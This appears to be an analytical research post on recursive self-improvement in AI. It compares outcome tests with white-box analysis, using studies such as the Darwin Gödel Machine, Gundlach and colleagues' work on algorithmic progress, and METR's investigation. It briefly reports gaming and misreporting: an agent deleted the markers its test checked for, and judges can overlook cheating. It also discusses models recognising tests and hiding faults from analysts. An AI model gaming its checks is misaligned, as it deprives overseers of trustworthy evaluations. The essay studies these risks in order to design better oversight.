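So far, search and testing have produced the working systems. Proof-based designs have stalled, and direct edits to a network's features have added little reasoning ability.

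But analysis can guide search. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a model reads code and logs to diagnose a failure before each change. This is white-box analysis, and it is consistent with Sutton's advice. He objected to people building in their own discoveries, and wanted the search for good approximations to be "by our methods, not by us". A laboratory with more chips can have a model read more code, so automated analysis is one way to use more computation. Sutton's argument applies much more strongly to analysis that depends on a few human experts.

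The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in a 2019 reply, *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity hadn't gone away. Modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, and people designed it because an object can appear anywhere. Sutton's essay also mentions convolution, as one of the few earlier ideas that these networks still use. The two disagree partly about degree, since convolution builds in far less human knowledge than a hand-written description of edges and shapes.

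### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of that gain. They trained small models and removed one innovation at a time, such as a newer optimiser or a different way of encoding word positions. Most innovations saved less than half of the computation. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7x, but the innovations together achieved only 7.9x.

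The missing gains seem to come from innovations that help more at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with the older LSTM networks at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach one level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early Transformers made training 352 times as efficient, and that a better balance between model size and training data added another factor of 3.7. These two changes make up 88% of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in doublings of efficiency.

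A laboratory that had kept scaling LSTMs would therefore have needed far more computation to make up for the lack of a better algorithm. Computing budgets for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, so 352x is roughly four years of growth. On a small computer, though, the Transformer would have looked like a much smaller improvement. This pattern fits Sutton's thesis quite well, because the Transformer is a general method that makes good use of more computation, but it doesn't fit the cruder idea that computation can replace new algorithms.

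The figures for 2023 are extrapolations from models with at most 29 million parameters. The two changes keep their majority share when the measured difference in scaling is varied by 25%, but better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed that difference. The study also stops at 2023, before most of the reinforcement learning (RL) behind reasoning models.

The result matters for recursive self-improvement (RSI) because an agent that screens ideas on small models could discard an advance as important as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some valuable algorithms might even make small models worse. To identify such methods, the agent would need either large experiments or an explanation of why a method should improve with scale.

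### What the recent acceleration says about computation

METR's investigation at Anthropic is consistent with the argument for scaling. In the findings that thezvi quotes, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. But compute kept growing at its old rate, which may still account for much of the old rate of progress. METR also attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, which itself takes a great deal of computation. An agent that learned to write code from huge amounts of data and now runs thousands of experiments is close to what Sutton recommended. METR has not published anything that attributes the gain to a study of the models' internals.

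The cause of the earlier acceleration, in 2024, is just as hard to identify. *METR Time Horizons* argues that RL gave companies about two extra years of progress essentially for free, since total compute costs grew no faster than before, and concludes that capability depends less on compute than people had believed. However, Epoch AI notes that several changes arrived within a few months of each other, including heavier use of RL and more computation per answer. Both apply computation to learning or search, so the gain was free only in the sense that total compute costs didn't grow faster.

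In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus attributes much of AI's recent progress to symbolic tools, such as code interpreters and verification, rather than to larger models. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results support this view on SWE-bench, where the gains came from better tools, but not on Polyglot, where switching models helped slightly more than better tools did.

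### Does self-improvement matter in deep learning?

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to read and rewrite its own program. In a deep-learning system, the training code is fairly short and readable, but most of what the system knows is in the weights, which nobody wrote and which are hard to read, like a compiled program. Critics of RSI therefore doubt that such a system could gain much by studying itself.

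The LessWrong post *Reasonable interpretations of Recursive Self Improvement are either trivial, tautological or false* similarly suggests that the standard training method may already be close to the best use of a given amount of computation. This method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors. If it is near the optimum, an AI could improve by getting more hardware but not by redesigning how it learns. One commenter gives only about a 20% chance that it is, because ordinary training ignores useful information, such as how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. The post also claims that architectures mostly don't matter. Gundlach and colleagues found something similar for small adjustments to the Transformer, but the switch from LSTMs to Transformers is a large exception.

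Another reply in the same discussion makes the best case for white-box analysis as a source of improvement. Training finds algorithms but leaves them buried in the network, mixed with noise from the search. Someone who understood one could run it separately with much less compute. For example, a short program plays noughts and crosses perfectly, while a language model uses its whole network on every move and still makes mistakes.

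But a model can often get this benefit without interpretability. For example, it can multiply two large numbers by writing and running a line of code, without anyone finding the circuit it would otherwise have used. Extracting an algorithm from the weights is worthwhile only if the algorithm is compact and neither people nor the model can already write it. Much of what a language model has learned may be a vast collection of facts and habits that no short program could replace.

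An older post, *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, argues that scaling has its own limits. A model's error falls as a power of the computation used to train it, so each further gain takes more computation. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, which means that halving the part of the error that training can remove takes about 1,700 times as much computation. With another study's exponent of 0.154, it takes about 90 times as much. The post concludes that scaling existing models is unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff by itself. The argument is persuasive about error but less so about research ability, because a small fall in error might make a model much more useful to researchers. The post acknowledges that the link between error and research ability is uncertain.

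### Improving people and AI together

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), both at Meta, question the aim of removing people from the self-improvement loop. They want developers to train AI specifically to do research with people, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and to build benchmarks for those skills. They expect this to be faster and safer than autonomous self-improvement.

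Weston and Foerster base their argument for speed on people and AI being good at different things. Major advances have also needed new data and new methods together, and researchers hit many dead ends before finding such combinations. In computer vision, for example, the breakthrough came from combining the ImageNet picture collection with the AlexNet network. Weston and Foerster report no experiment that compares the two routes. Anthropic's study of research decisions mildly supports their argument, because its models' suggestions did well where a person had chosen badly and poorly where the person had chosen well. A team could benefit from this only if it could tell in advance which situation it was in.

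The proposal also implies that people should become better researchers, and faster output doesn't show whether they have. One test would have some researchers work with an AI for six months while others worked without it, then give both groups a new problem and no AI. If the first group did no better, the AI would have helped with their work without making them better researchers. Co-improvement might still be safer, but human review could become the slowest step as the models improved.

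### Which approach measures improvement better

Outcome measures apply to every form of self-improvement. A swap test can compare two coding agents or two training procedures, and its result is in the same units whether the code or the weights changed. Internal measures don't transfer between forms, because nobody can compare a list of strengthened features with a rewritten search tool.

The main weakness of outcome scores is that they can rise for the wrong reason. For example, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine removed the markers its test looked for. A better test would have caught this, but someone has to suspect a problem before writing that test, and looking inside the system is a good way to find out what to suspect.

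Measured efficiency can rise even when the algorithm stays the same, depending on the baseline used for comparison. Suppose a laboratory trains the same Transformer design every year, one that uses only part of its network for each word, and increases only the computing budget. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency advantage over an LSTM would rise by about 63% a year. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer would stay at 2x. If research effort tripled each year, the feedback strength $r$ would be about 0.44 with the LSTM as the baseline and zero with the ordinary Transformer. Inspecting the training code would show that the algorithm hadn't changed.

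Good outcome tests are also getting harder to build. Drawing on METR's evaluations of public models, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. METR also cautions, according to Infobae, that Anthropic's capability index may overstate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify.

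An outcome audit is still clearly the better way to measure the size of a gain. White-box analysis is more useful for deciding what the audit should test and whether the gain is the kind people think it is.

### Trusting a change before wide testing

Tests are worst at detecting rare failures. If a change causes a serious failure once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests will miss it about 90% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a laboratory needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. Anthropic was running about 30,000 agents at a time on one internal platform in August 2026, so if each did a single task, such a failure would occur about three times. The tests must also resemble real use, and it is doubtful that they do when a model can recognise them as tests.

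Analysis can cover cases that no test has tried. The code of the Huxley-Gödel Machine's error-resolving function shows that it never repairs anything, whatever error occurs, and a proof covers every case its axioms describe. When a change to a model's weights strengthens a feature known to cause misbehaviour, as in OpenAI's experiments, that is a good reason to stop, but an update that strengthens no known bad feature could still be harmful in a way that nobody has labelled.

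Explaining why a change works matters most when the change will be used at a larger scale than it was tested at. Kaplan scaling, an early rule for dividing computation between model size and training data, came from experiments on small models. It worked well near the sizes tested but increasingly badly above them, which more tests at the original sizes would not have revealed. Later researchers traced the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to leaving some parameters out of the count. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following the rule at 2023 computing budgets would have required 3.7 times as much computation as necessary.

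Weston and Foerster correctly argue that people in the self-improvement loop get more opportunities to steer it. But they also list the interpretability of modifications as an open problem for systems that change their own algorithms. A reviewer who can't tell what a change does can still judge it only by its test scores.

### Designs that use both

A sensible design would test every change by its results and reserve close internal analysis for a few. Suppose a loop accepts 400 changes a month. Each would have to pass an outcome test that reveals only whether it was accepted, as the REUSE rule does. A model could also read every code edit, which costs little. Analysts would then study in depth:

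- changes to the improver or the evaluator;
- gains that appear in the development score but not in the audit;
- gains that seem too large for the edit that produced them;
- changes that will go into the next model, where they are harder to undo.

They should also check a random sample of changes, because studying only suspicious ones gives no estimate of how many faults the selection misses. If 20 randomly chosen changes all turn out to be sound, up to 14% of all changes could still have a fault of the kind the analysts can detect, again at 95% confidence. With 60 sound changes, the limit falls to about 5%. Comparing a network's features for each of those 60 changes would take a lot of work, so random sampling suits code edits better than weight updates.

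The two methods can also check each other. Before an audit, an analyst would explain what a change does and predict where it should help. For example, if a gain comes from formatting, it should disappear under a grader that ignores format. A correct prediction supports the explanation, and a wrong one means the analyst has misunderstood the change or the test.

The self-improvement loop should get as little feedback as possible from white-box analysis. If it receives information about which internal signs lead to rejection, later versions may lack those signs but still have the fault. Analysts could reserve some methods for versions that have passed every other test.

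Outside evaluators could do some of this work within a company. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said that more access gives reviewers a clearer picture, and that Anthropic's embedded evaluators will be separate from METR's investigation. Such evaluators could examine a few important changes and publish their judgement without publishing the method.

### The cases side by side

The costs in the table are not strictly comparable. The dollar figures cover computing for particular runs but not the researchers' time, while Bot Mutiny's figures for METR's investigation imply about 28 person-weeks of work and don't include computing.

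| Case | What it measures | Access it needs | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel machine | Whether a change raises expected utility, given the axioms | A formal description of the code, hardware and environment | Proof search that could take longer than any practical machine can run | Errors in the axioms; useful changes that have no proof |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding skill, and the benefit of letting the improver change | The agent's code and logs, and a benchmark | About $22,000 for the main run and $10,000 for each control | Whether later agents are better improvers |
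| Zhou's self-graded training | The gap between a judge's approval and correctness | A trainable model and an answer key | Small: a 4-billion-parameter model and 128 training problems | Open-ended work that has no answer key |
| PostTrainBench | How well an agent trains a small model once | The agent, a base model and one GPU | Roughly $1,440 to $1,590 for Opus 4.6 to attempt all 28 tasks | Gains over several generations; cheating that the judge overlooks |
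| Model diffing | Which internal features an update changed | The activations of both versions | 100 million pairs of activations in one study, plus labelling | Much of the variation; skill at making improvements |
| Anthropic's automation index | The share of research work that AI leads | Internal messages and documents | Model time to rate the records, and people to check the ratings | Whether research goes faster; which work matters most |
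| Kwa's uplift estimate | Researcher output implied by the amount of merged code | Code counts, and how researchers divided their time before AI | Very little once the records exist | The value of the code: eight times as much is not eight times the research |
| METR's investigation | The pace of capability growth, with a judgement of its cause | Unreleased models' scores, compute records and interviews | Two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks | A causal test; public evidence for its main judgements |
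| Feedback strength | Whether software gains return as larger gains | Several years of data on efficiency and research effort | Little with public data; much more for trials that assign staff and chips | Recent changes in the loop; growth that depends on the baseline |
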